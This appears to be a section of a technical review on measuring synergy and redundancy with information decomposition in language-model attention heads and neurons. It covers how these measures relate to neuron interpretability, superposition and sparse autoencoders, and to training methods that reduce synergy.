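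The method and the name come from brain research. *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022) used brain scans to link redundant interactions with the senses and movement, and synergistic ones with complex cognition. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues see the same organisation in language models, whose early and late layers handle input and output. They acknowledge that the comparison depends on what they treat as time. Unlike a brain, a transformer has no natural time axis. They followed information from token to token, but could have followed it from layer to layer.

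Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), a separate team, reached a similar but messier result in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*. They calculated the same two atoms while models answered ten math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. In Qwen3-8B, the synergistic heads were mainly in layers 11 to 23. They appeared earlier in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, and alternated with redundant heads in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma3-12B the pattern was broad and noisy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that synergy concentrates away from the outermost layers in every model, a much weaker claim than that synergistic heads form a core in the middle layers. They do not claim that language models and brains are biologically equivalent.

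The two teams' results also differ on easy tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that synergistic and redundant heads are mixed together on the easy questions of the ARC benchmark and separate into two groups only on the hard ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found their core with prompts as simple as a question about why people wear sunglasses.

### What the ranks can't show

Ranks say nothing about amounts. In this invented example, every head has far more redundancy than synergy:

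| Head | Synergy (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.45 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.40 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.35 | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Heads C and D are classed as "synergistic", although each has at least eight times as much redundancy as synergy. The differences in rank always average zero because both columns contain the same numbers, so every model must have some heads above zero and some below, unless all the differences are zero. Training changes where those heads are. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also rescaled each model's curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves can't show that one model is more synergistic than another, or that Pythia-1B gained synergy during training.

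Zhang and colleagues subtract the redundancy in bits from the synergy in bits, which gives the score a meaningful zero. But their measure uses minimum mutual information, which counts two sources as overlapping whenever both are informative. Suppose two heads are independent, and each head's norm gives 1 bit about its own next value. Together they give 2 bits about their joint future, so whole-minus-sum synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Yet persistent synergy comes out at 2 bits. Four of the other atoms are −1 bit each, which keeps the total across all sixteen atoms at 2 bits. If the two heads are exact duplicates, persistent synergy is 0 and persistent redundancy is 1 bit.

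A head can therefore score highly because its activity is steady and unlike that of other heads, even if it never combines with them. Riedl and Rosas state that the study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used minimum mutual information too, but its methods section gives Williams and Beer's original formula, which also treats independent sources as overlapping.

A researcher could detect the problem with a null model, made by cutting each head's series into long blocks and shuffling the blocks separately for each head. This removes any relationship between heads but preserves each head's own steadiness, so independent heads would keep their high synergy scores. Riedl and Rosas recommend block-shuffled comparisons for analyses of this kind, and they note that pairwise ranks need a null model and can't detect interactions among three or more heads.

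The norm also discards most of what a head computes. If a head writes one list of numbers for French text and the same list with all the signs reversed for English, its output identifies the language perfectly, but the norm is the same in both cases and gives 0 bits about the language. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the norm is a simplification. They also left out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the units usually called a language model's neurons. Zhang and colleagues included MLPs, but represented each layer's entire MLP by one norm. They found a gradual change with depth in Qwen3-4B, and a sharper one when they added the attention output.

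The choice of target matters most for interpretability. These studies decompose the information a pair of heads carries about its own next norms, not about a word, a fact or a correct answer. A pair could therefore be highly synergistic in this sense even if each head has an obvious meaning.

### Removing and training the synergistic heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues next switched off heads or experts in four models, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much this changed the models' next-token probabilities. The intact and altered versions both received text that the intact model had written, so differences couldn't build up over a reply. Removing the most synergistic components first changed the predictions more than removing components in random order.

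They then added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to randomly chosen heads, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant heads. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking when they removed heads from Gemma3-12B and tested it on GSM8K.

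These experiments show that the ranking picks out important heads, but two things other than synergy could explain the results. The top-ranked heads may have few duplicates, like the neurons that Proca and colleagues removed from small networks. The ranking also favours the middle layers, and both teams compared the top heads with random heads drawn from across the model, so the damage may come from disturbing those layers. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would separate the effect of the heads from the effect of the layers.

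Other researchers have found that models often perform nearly as well with middle layers removed, which seems to conflict with the idea that those layers contain a critical core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the tasks in those tests didn't require much integration of information. Zhang and colleagues note that multi-step math tasks are the most sensitive to missing layers.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its attention heads, either the most synergistic half, the most redundant half, or a random half. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers it produces, training the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

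The gains, measured as Hedges' g (the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread between runs), were about 1.4 against random heads and about 5.0 against redundant heads. The 5.0 means that the gap is large compared with the variation between runs, which doesn't imply that the model solved many more problems. Each group had only five runs, so a rough 95% interval for the 1.4 extends from about 0 to 2.8. The advantage over redundant heads is therefore much better established than the advantage over random ones.

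The researchers also kept the best of six checkpoints from each reinforcement-learning run, judged by accuracy on MATH itself, which tends to raise the reported scores. They attribute the lack of a difference under supervised fine-tuning to memorisation, which they think can happen anywhere in the model. But the supervised runs also used a different training dataset, so the training method wasn't the only thing that changed.

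### Other components and other sources

Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, studied groups of three attention heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. For each of 500 problems from GSM8K, Bouchaffra recorded which tokens each head weighted most heavily, then compared the entropies of single heads, pairs and triples. Every triple came out as redundant.

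The sample is probably too small to support this. Nearly all of BERT's pairs share about 6.215 units of information, which is the natural logarithm of 500. The formula gives this value when each head's record is different for every problem, so that any one head identifies the problem. Every triple would then score −6.215, a strongly redundant value, whatever the heads were doing. Bouchaffra's example triple from GPT-2 scored −5.403.

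Some work uses PID terms without calculating PID atoms. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) classifies heads in models that process both images and text by masking one type of input at a time. Heads that respond mainly to one type are modality-specific, and the remaining informative heads are "synergy heads". The "redundant" heads are those with almost no information, which is not what redundancy means in PID.

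Other studies do calculate the atoms, but for a model's inputs or text rather than its components. Xiu and colleagues treat the image and the question as the two sources and a vision-language model's answer as the target. Across 26 models, synergy was high on a test of general visual reasoning and lower on medical questions, where models relied more on the text alone. The researchers also retrained LLaVA-1.5 and found that it learned to combine images and text mainly in its second training stage, which used instructions about images.

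Synergy between inputs doesn't imply synergy between neurons, because a model can combine its inputs and store the result in a single neuron, as one of the small exclusive-or networks did.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) decomposes a model's written reasoning instead. If one step calculates 3x, the next calculates 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y, the two steps are synergistic about the answer. If a step only repeats earlier work, it is redundant. The paper uses this distinction to build an index of repetitiveness, whose correlation with the length of the reasoning was between 0.73 and 0.95 for three models on GSM8K. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) uses PID to check attempts to make a trained model forget particular information.

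| Study | Sources | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Norms of two heads or experts | The same norms at the next token |
| Zhang and colleagues | Norms of two heads or layers | The same norms at the next token |
| Bouchaffra | Most-weighted tokens of two or three heads | None |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and question | The model's answer |
| Halder and colleagues | Steps of written reasoning | The final answer |

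### Should claims of emergence rest on measured synergy?

Researchers often call an ability "emergent" when a system has it but its parts seem not to. Riedl and Rosas argue that such claims are too vague to dispute, and propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They point out that this condition doesn't depend on how performance is scored. Some earlier reports of abilities that appear suddenly in larger language models may be artefacts of scoring.

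They describe three tests. One checks whether pairs of parts have any synergy about their own joint future. Another checks whether a summary of the entire system, V, has unique information about the system's future that the individual parts lack. The last is easier to calculate:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(part now; V next)

Suppose two heads each switch randomly between high and low activity, but whether they match stays the same from token to token. If V records whether they match, V gives 1 bit about its own future and each head gives 0 bits about V's future, so Ψ = 1 and the test detects synergy. If ten heads all copy one lasting bit and V is that bit, Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl and Rosas warn that a negative value is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts redundant information many times.

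One objection to PID is that it is too demanding when simpler measures exist. Riedl and Rosas reply that researchers can keep the simpler measures and use PID to interpret them. They make a similar case for O-information, which is easier to calculate but still needs the distinction between redundancy and synergy. Another objection is that attention heads, groups of AI agents, and teams of people and AI work too differently for one framework. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ, and say that whether their predictions succeed will decide if the comparison is more than an analogy.

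A more serious difficulty is that the pairwise test is easy to pass. Together, the two unrelated heads described earlier provide 2 bits about their joint future, and each alone provides 1 bit. With minimum mutual information as the redundancy measure, the redundancy is 1 bit and the synergy is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, so the pair shows a capacity for emergence although neither head affects the other. Riedl and Rosas's own reporting guidelines offer a safeguard by recommending that researchers test their method on cases with known answers, including one in which each source has only unique information, and repeat the analysis with a second redundancy measure that could disagree with the first.

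Their main example inside language models, the synergistic core, also fits their condition poorly. The condition concerns outcomes relevant to the task, but the core study measured synergy about future norms. The experiments that damaged or trained the heads link the core to the task, but their results have the other explanations given above. Rosas is an author of both papers.

Riedl and Rosas do make predictions that could fail. They expect O-information to change from positive to negative during grokking. They also expect a model trained to reason in writing to have less synergy within each step of computation than its base model, because it combines some of the information through the text it writes. They propose to test the second prediction with the synergy-redundancy rank, but that rank averages zero across the heads of every model, so it can't show that one model has less synergy than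 another. Their guidelines also allow comparisons by amounts expressed as a share of the total information, which would work for this test.

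## How synergy relates to the interpretability of single neurons

Two attention heads can carry synergistic information about their own later activity even when each has an obvious meaning, so the synergy measured in language models doesn't explain why people find single neurons hard to interpret. Researchers usually discuss that problem in terms of polysemanticity and superposition. Neither implies synergy or is implied by it.

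### Polysemanticity, superposition and synergy

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as French text and recipes. A layer holds features in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap but some decoder can still recover each feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that polysemanticity, unlike superposition, depends on the choice of axes. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons, rotating the layer by 45 degrees makes both neurons polysemantic, but the number of features stays the same and their directions remain at right angles.

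Synergy also depends on the axes, the target and how common each input is. In the earlier example, a single neuron stores two features with opposite signs. Suppose its activation is +1 for French text, −1 for recipes, and 0 for a text that is neither or both. The neuron is polysemantic, and the two features are in superposition because they share one dimension. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the other, each has an entropy of 0.29 bits and the neuron gives 0.26 bits about it. The only ambiguity is that a French recipe, which is rare, produces the same activation as a text with neither feature. There is no synergy because there is only one neuron.

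This neuron isn't hard to read if the researcher looks at its lowest activations as well as its highest. If both features push the activation up by 1 instead, an activation of 1 is equally likely to mean French or recipe, and the neuron gives only 0.19 bits about each feature. This makes the neuron harder to read, but there is still no synergy.

Two neurons that are each easy to interpret can have the maximum possible synergy. Suppose one neuron fires at night and the other fires for objects that are "grue" (green by day and blue at night). Someone whose language had this word could easily label both neurons, yet all of the neurons' information about whether an object currently looks green or blue is synergistic.

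Cases like this are common among well-separated neurons. If Z₁ and Z₂ are statistically independent, then for any target T

I₁₂ = I₁ + I(Z₂;T|Z₁) ≥ I₁ + I₂

where I(Z₂;T|Z₁) is what neuron 2 adds once neuron 1 is known. Neuron 1 reveals nothing about neuron 2, so none of what neuron 2 gives about the target can be a repeat. Independent neurons therefore never have net redundancy about anything, and they usually have net synergy about whatever depends on both of them. *Localizing synergies of hidden factors across complex systems* (2025) turns this into a tool for data from brains and genes. It fits a set of hidden factors to the data and then calculates the O-information of each observed variable together with the factors. Under the Gaussian model that it uses, the result is always zero or negative, and the most negative values pick out the variables that combine several factors.

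Superposition without synergy is possible with more than one neuron as well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through three features that share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The activations are:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

As long as at most one feature is present, neuron 1 alone settles whether it is A, and neuron 2 alone settles whether it is B or C. The upper limit on synergy, I₁₂ − max(I₁, I₂), is then zero for every feature, so no measure without negative atoms can find any. (If all three features are present equally, the activations cancel to zero and no decoder can distinguish this input from an empty one.)

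| Layer | Polysemantic neurons? | Superposition? | Balance of synergy and redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, two features with opposite signs | Yes | Yes | Neither is possible |
| "Night" and "grue" neurons | No | No | 1 bit of synergy about visible colour |
| Two neurons, two continuous features, rotated by 45° | Yes | No | 2.34 bits of net synergy about each feature |
| Two neurons, three features at 120° | Yes | Yes | Net redundancy about each feature |

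### Spread out but easy to decode

Synergy does predict what inspecting neurons one at a time will reveal when a rotation has spread a feature over many of them. In the evenly rotated layer of 768 neurons, nobody would discover a feature by studying any one neuron, but a linear probe trained on labelled examples could still recover it. A linear probe is a simple model that predicts the feature from a weighted sum of the activations.

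Whether a feature sits in one neuron is therefore a separate matter from whether it is hard to decode, and all four combinations occur:

| | A weighted sum recovers the target | A weighted sum fails |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | A rotated feature | Exclusive-or |
| No synergy | A feature with its own neuron | Two features with opposite signs in one neuron |

In the bottom right case, a decoder with a ReLU can still read both features when they are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that a low score from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent. The difference between decoders grows with *k*, the number of features present at once. A single linear map that recovers every combination needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as *k*², while decoders that search for the sparsest explanation can work with a width roughly proportional to *k*.

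Sparse probing measures how spread out a feature is by limiting a probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one, and comparing its accuracy with that of a probe that uses the whole layer. The loss in accuracy roughly corresponds to the information, in bits, in the whole layer minus the information in its best neuron, which is the synergy that minimum mutual information gives. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises the best-known experiment of this kind, by Gurnee and colleagues in 2023. They found that the early layers of language models tend to represent many features in superposition, and that the middle layers include dedicated neurons for some high-level features.

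A good probing score doesn't mean that a neuron responds specifically to the target, however. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, probed for 1,500 two-word phrases in a language model. The selected neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a random example with the phrase gets a higher score than a random example without it. But the text that activated each of these neurons most contained the phrase close to 0% of the time. Both can be true when a phrase is rare. Suppose a phrase makes up one token in 100,000, and a neuron fires on 2% of all tokens, including every occurrence of the phrase. Its AUC is 0.99, yet 1,999 of every 2,000 firings are on other tokens.

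### Evidence that single neurons mislead

In a test of automated labelling, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

Researchers usually label a neuron by reading the inputs that activate it most, but this can also suggest the wrong meaning. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a Google language model, could seem to encode one simple concept when it encoded something far more complex, and so could a weighted mixture of neurons. The paper attributes this to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and the narrowness of ordinary text collections. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the BERT study found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions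 about as often as for neurons. A coherent pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is special.

The neurons in this study were coordinates of BERT's embedding space, a shared space that layers add their outputs to. Nothing in the architecture makes those axes special, so one would expect random directions to do about as well. The finding is much weaker evidence about neurons that are direct outputs of an activation function.

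In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested neurons of that kind. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier with ReLU neurons, trained to recognise types of places. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activity was in its top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had labelled with colours, textures, objects and other concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the two sets of regions overlapped on more than 4% of the total area they covered.

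The researchers then applied a random rotation to the layer and repeated the test. The rotated layer has exactly the same information, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. This is the closest thing to a direct test of how synergy through rotation would affect interpretability. The drop also shows that training had not left the layer at an arbitrary rotation. The test is lenient, though, because four percent is a low threshold and the researchers kept only the best-matching concept for each unit, so a polysemantic unit could pass.

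*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reconciles the results for BERT and AlexNet. It reports the rotation test on newer image classifiers, where rotation did not make the neurons less interpretable in layers with no activation function. In one such layer, rotation increased the number of interpretable units.

Research on pairs of neurons has also used the word "synergy", with another meaning. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, gave each neuron in an early layer of an image classifier an interpretability index (II), which is the average similarity between the five images that activate the neuron most. For two neurons *a* and *b*, they defined

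synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

The formula has the same form as minimum-mutual-information synergy, but it has no target and doesn't measure information. Adding two noisy copies of one feature averages out some of the noise, which can make the top images more alike and the score positive, even though the copies have net redundancy about that feature. The researchers found that pairs with correlated activity had slightly higher scores. An exclusive-or pair could get a low score, because the sum is highest only when both neurons are on, which is one of the two patterns for which the target is 0.

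Most pairs scored below zero, so adding a second neuron usually made the top images less coherent, though a fair number scored above zero. Neurons that were already interpretable had less to gain from their best partner, as expected if synergy made neurons hard to interpret. But some of that relationship follows from the formula itself, which subtracts the neuron's own index. Klindt and colleagues also found that directions based on clusters of similar activation patterns were more interpretable than single neurons. The same gap appeared in untrained networks, so learning can't fully explain it.

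### Evidence that neurons are readable

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on sentences that require the right verb form, such as "The parents are". For each of several sets of units, they searched for the smallest group that preserved the model's preference for the correct verb when they fixed all other units at their average values. The groups were about 100 times smaller for the neurons' activations (the values that come out of the activation function) than for the outputs of the same MLP layers. An MLP's output is a weighted mixture of its activations and can't contain information that they lack, so the difference lies in how the information is spread over the coordinates.

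The neurons at first did slightly worse than features from sparse autoencoders, a popular alternative to neurons, but matched them when Arora and colleagues used a better method for estimating each unit's influence. With that method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

Arora and colleagues then studied questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons for this question, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is strong evidence that some neurons have clear roles, but weaker evidence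 about typical neurons, since the 23 were chosen for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues also say that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined transcoders, which were meant to replace neurons. A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, many features had nearly the same input and output weights as a single neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of each transcoder's features, but in the late layers they typically accounted for about half of feature activity or more. They were scarce in the early layers.

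The researchers argue that neuron features are the only part of a transcoder that reliably matches something in the model, partly because other features vary between training runs. But their counts suggest that this depends on the transcoder's size. Neuron features made up 78% of the features that recurred in a second training run for transcoders with 32,000 features, and 48% for those with a million.

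Their most useful result for interpretability comes from testing how well text that activates one neuron can be told apart from other text. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used examples from the whole range. A typical neuron feature also fires only about a third as often as the neuron it matches. A neuron can therefore have one clear meaning when it is very active and several when it is mildly active. Someone who reads only the top examples sees only the clear meaning, but mutual information depends on all of the activations.

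In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model whose neurons have to specialise. The model has five layers, was trained on simple children's stories, and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. To score a neuron, a language model described the text that activates it, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would also activate it. The average accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. Random guessing gives 0.5, so the sparse neurons were about three and a half times as far above chance. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 0.667, which suggests that most of the gain came from sparse activity rather than the extra neurons.

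They then trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. A simple calculation suggests that this much mixing doesn't have to produce synergy. Suppose a concept appears on one token in 1,000, and an on-off neuron fires for it and for 149 other concepts, all equally rare and independent. When the neuron fires, the concept is present only 0.7% of the time, so nobody could label the neuron with it. But the neuron still provides 0.0028 bits of information about the concept, a quarter of the concept's entropy of 0.0114 bits. If five such neurons respond to the concept, their separate contributions add up to more than its entropy, so the layer has net redundancy about it.

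The calculation shows that interpreting a neuron and measuring synergy are different tasks. Interpreting a neuron means finding a description that fits its activity, while measuring synergy means choosing a target and asking how the neurons divide the information about it. No description fits a neuron that mixes 150 concepts, but the neuron still contributes useful information about the target. The networks that Adler and colleagues trained on logical formulas have neurons of this kind.

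### Looking for a better set of units

If the neurons are a poor set of axes, a researcher can look for a better one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rewrite a layer's activations *x* as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x′ = Σ zᵢdᵢ

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The entries of *z* are the SAE's units, called latents, and there are usually many more of them than neurons. Each latent has a direction *dᵢ*. The first part of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction *x′*. The second penalises latent activity, so only a few latents tend to be active on each input, and *λ* sets the balance between the two parts. If the layer's features are sparse and lie along fixed directions, the SAE should ideally give each feature its own latent, even when there are more features than neurons.

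*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and found that randomly chosen latents were easier to interpret and more specific than randomly chosen MLP neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) described each feature as a group of neurons that act together. These features were about as interpretable as SAE latents and better for steering the model's behaviour. The same neurons took part in several features, and the model represented specific concepts by adding neurons to the group for a broader concept.

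The success of SAEs doesn't show why neurons were hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that such methods can recover interpretable features even from layers without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports the more worrying result that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

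Nobody appears to have measured synergy about the same targets in both a layer's neurons and its SAE's latents. Size is not necessarily the obstacle, since *Shannon observables* (2025) calculated degrees of redundancy and vulnerability for up to 2,048 units, although layers that wide have severe sampling problems. The closest existing measurements address other questions. Bereska and colleagues calculate each latent's share of the total activity, take the entropy of these shares in nats, and exponentiate it to get the number of "effective features". Four equally active latents give four effective features, or two per neuron in a layer of two neurons. This measures superposition, but it involves no target, and rotating the neurons would not change it if the SAE found the same features.

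*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) comes closer. It keeps random subsets of latents, records how the model behaves, and measures the fraction of the variation in behaviour that remains after adding up each latent's separate effect. If two latents are each kept half of the time, this fraction is zero when their effects add, a third when the response requires both, and one when the response is their exclusive-or. The score captures interaction but misses information that is spread across units without interaction. A rotated feature would score zero because a weighted sum of the units' activations recovers it, even though no single unit represents it.

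A comparison of synergy before and after applying an SAE would also depend heavily on the measure. When 768 neurons evenly share 768 yes-or-no features, each present in 5% of inputs, whole-minus-sum synergy about each feature is −0.31 bits. A perfect SAE would give each feature its own latent, and the value would rise to 0. By this measure the SAE moves the layer towards synergy, even though each feature was spread across the neurons before and is now in a single latent. The information in all of the units minus the information in the best one gives a more sensible answer, because it falls from 0.29 bits to 0.

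The result would depend on the target too, because SAEs often split a broad feature into several narrow ones. Suppose that 5% of texts mention an animal, that each of these texts mentions exactly one of ten equally common animals, and that an SAE has a perfectly labeled latent for each animal. Each latent alone gives 0.022 bits about whether a text mentions an animal. Together the ten give 0.286 bits, about 0.07 more than the sum of their separate contributions, and this difference is the net synergy. If the original layer had a single animal neuron, the SAE would have added synergy about animals while making each unit more specific. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports the related problem that a group of latents can jointly represent a concept that varies continuously. The paper proposes finding such groups by how strongly the latents' activities depend on one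 another.

### How much of the problem synergy explains

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* lists rotated features, redundancy in response to noise during training, and a shortage of neurons as competing explanations of polysemanticity, and says that nobody has measured their relative contributions in a trained model. Chance is another possible explanation. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* cites a proof that random starting weights can make features share neurons even when there are more neurons than features. For example, if 1,000 features each settled on one of 10,000 neurons at random, about 50 pairs of features would land on the same neuron. This kind of sharing makes neurons polysemantic without any synergy about the features, since each feature is still encoded in one neuron.

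Spreading is probably a major reason why single coordinates are hard to read in the shared stream of a language model and in the outputs of its MLPs. Random directions looked as coherent as axes in BERT, and circuits made of MLP outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made of activations. Spreading explains less for neurons that come straight out of an activation function. Random rotation destroyed most of AlexNet's detectors, so the trained neurons were far from the synergistic arrangement that such a rotation produces. The strongest activations of language-model neurons are also often as clear as those of learned features. Early layers may be an exception, since Gurnee and colleagues found more superposition there and Shabalin and Piotrowski found few neuron features.

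How well synergy explains why single neurons are hard to interpret also depends on how synergy is defined. If it means the information a group of neurons gives about a feature beyond what its best member gives, there will be synergy whenever the feature is spread over several neurons that aren't copies of each other, whether because the features are rotated relative to the neurons, because there are more features than neurons, or for some other reason. The explanation is then true, but it says little more than that no single neuron holds the feature. If synergy means net synergy, which is synergy minus redundancy, the explanation says more, but it fails for many rare features, because neurons that are nearly useless to someone trying to interpret them can still be more redundant than synergistic.

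Synergy is most useful as an explanation in the case Ver Steeg and colleagues had in mind, where the network's concepts differ from the researcher's. To multiply two numbers *x* and *y*, for example, a network can calculate (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with some neurons that respond to the sum and others that respond to the difference. A researcher who looks for neurons that represent *x* or *y* will find that every neuron mixes the two, and that recovering either number takes both kinds of neuron. The same neurons are easy to interpret for someone who looks for the sum and the difference.

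## How networks can be trained for less synergy, and what that costs

Networks that compute the same outputs can divide information among their neurons differently, so a training method can favour divisions in which single neurons carry more of it. Ver Steeg and colleagues built such a method in 2017. Later researchers used related ideas to score trained networks and to give each neuron its own training goal. Others have argued that some synergy is worth keeping.

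### A decoder that cannot use synergy

An autoencoder's encoder turns an image into the activations of a few latent units, and its decoder turns those activations back into pixels. Training normally adjusts the weights of both, but Ver Steeg and colleagues trained only the encoder. They calculated the decoder's weights from how often each unit is on when a pixel is on and when that pixel is off, assuming the units are independent given the pixel's value. Correlational importance measures the error from this assumption, so the decoder's own predictions always have a correlational importance of zero.

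When units and pixels are on-off variables, the decoder gives pixel *i* this probability of being on:

P(Xᵢ=1 | z) = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·zⱼ), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)

wᵢⱼ = log [ P(Zⱼ=1|Xᵢ=1) · P(Zⱼ=0|Xᵢ=0) / ( P(Zⱼ=0|Xᵢ=1) · P(Zⱼ=1|Xᵢ=0) ) ]

bᵢ = log [ P(Xᵢ=1) / P(Xᵢ=0) ] + Σⱼ log [ P(Zⱼ=0|Xᵢ=1) / P(Zⱼ=0|Xᵢ=0) ]

At each training step, the program encodes a batch of images, calculates the weights from that batch, reconstructs the images, and adjusts the encoder to reduce the error. It also keeps a running average of the statistics, which it uses on new images.

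Suppose a pixel is on in half of the images, and a unit is on 80% of the time when the pixel is on and 20% of the time when it is off. The unit's weight is log 16 = 2.77 and the constant is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. When the unit is on, the decoder gives the pixel a probability of σ(1.39) = 80%, which is correct. If we add an exact copy of the unit, the decoder counts the same evidence twice and gives 94% instead of 80%. The average loss on this pixel rises from 0.72 to 0.89 bits, so the method discourages duplicates as well as synergy.

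If the pixel is the exclusive-or of two units, both weights are zero and the decoder can only guess. But an ordinary decoder of this shape fails too, because no weighted sum computes exclusive-or. What the calculated weights rule out in addition is synergy in which one unit cancels interference in another. The Gaussian version of the method shows this. For standardised variables, its decoder multiplies unit *j* by

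uⱼ = [ρⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ²)] / (1 + R), where R = Σ ρⱼ² / (1 − ρⱼ²)

and ρⱼ is the unit's correlation with the pixel. In the earlier Gaussian example, the two units have correlations of 1/2 and 3/4 with the target and −0.10 with each other. The calculated weights are 0.25 and 0.65, while the best possible weights are 0.58 and 0.81. With the calculated weights, 22% of the target's variance remains unexplained, compared with 10% for the best ones.

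The zero applies to the decoder, not to the real relationship between the units and the pixels. The two units in this example still have 0.64 bits of correlational importance about the target. Training steers the encoder away from such units because they lead to poor reconstructions, but Ver Steeg and colleagues did not measure how much synergy remained after training.

They considered minimising union synergy instead, but judged it too restrictive because, for Gaussian variables, it means predicting each pixel from its single best unit alone. They suggested that a penalty of adjustable strength might work better than forcing synergy to zero.

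### The test on three-letter words

Ver Steeg and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten three-letter words. They chose eight common letters for each position, which allows 512 combinations. They trained on the 149 that are English words and tested on the other 363. Each letter always had the same image. They gave each method nine latent units, because three on-off units can distinguish the eight letters in one position.

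Ideally, each unit would deal with one letter position. To score this, they squared a unit's decoder weights, calculated what share of the total fell in each position, and took the entropy of the shares. The score is 0 if a unit's weights all lie in one position and reaches its maximum of log 3, about 1.10, if they are spread evenly over all three. The table's third column converts each score into an equivalent number of equally weighted positions.

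| Method | Score | Equivalent positions per unit | Error on training words | Error on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy-minimising, binary | 0.558 | 1.7 | 12.94 | 48.12 |
| Synergy-minimising, Gaussian | 0.670 | 2.0 | 58.68 | 91.26 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.824 | 2.3 | 49.83 | 85.23 |
| InfoMax | 0.849 | 2.3 | 49.83 | 85.23 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.950 | 2.6 | 49.83 | 85.23 |
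| Plain autoencoder | 1.07 | 2.9 | 35.98 | 73.67 |
| Autoencoder trained on noisy images | 1.08 | 2.9 | 38.26 | 76.40 |

The units in both synergy-minimising versions came closer to representing single letters than those in any other method, although even the binary version's units typically covered more than one position. Ver Steeg and colleagues conclude that the most disentangled method also reconstructs best. This is true of the binary version, but the Gaussian version has the second-best disentanglement score and the worst reconstructions of any method, on both old and new words.

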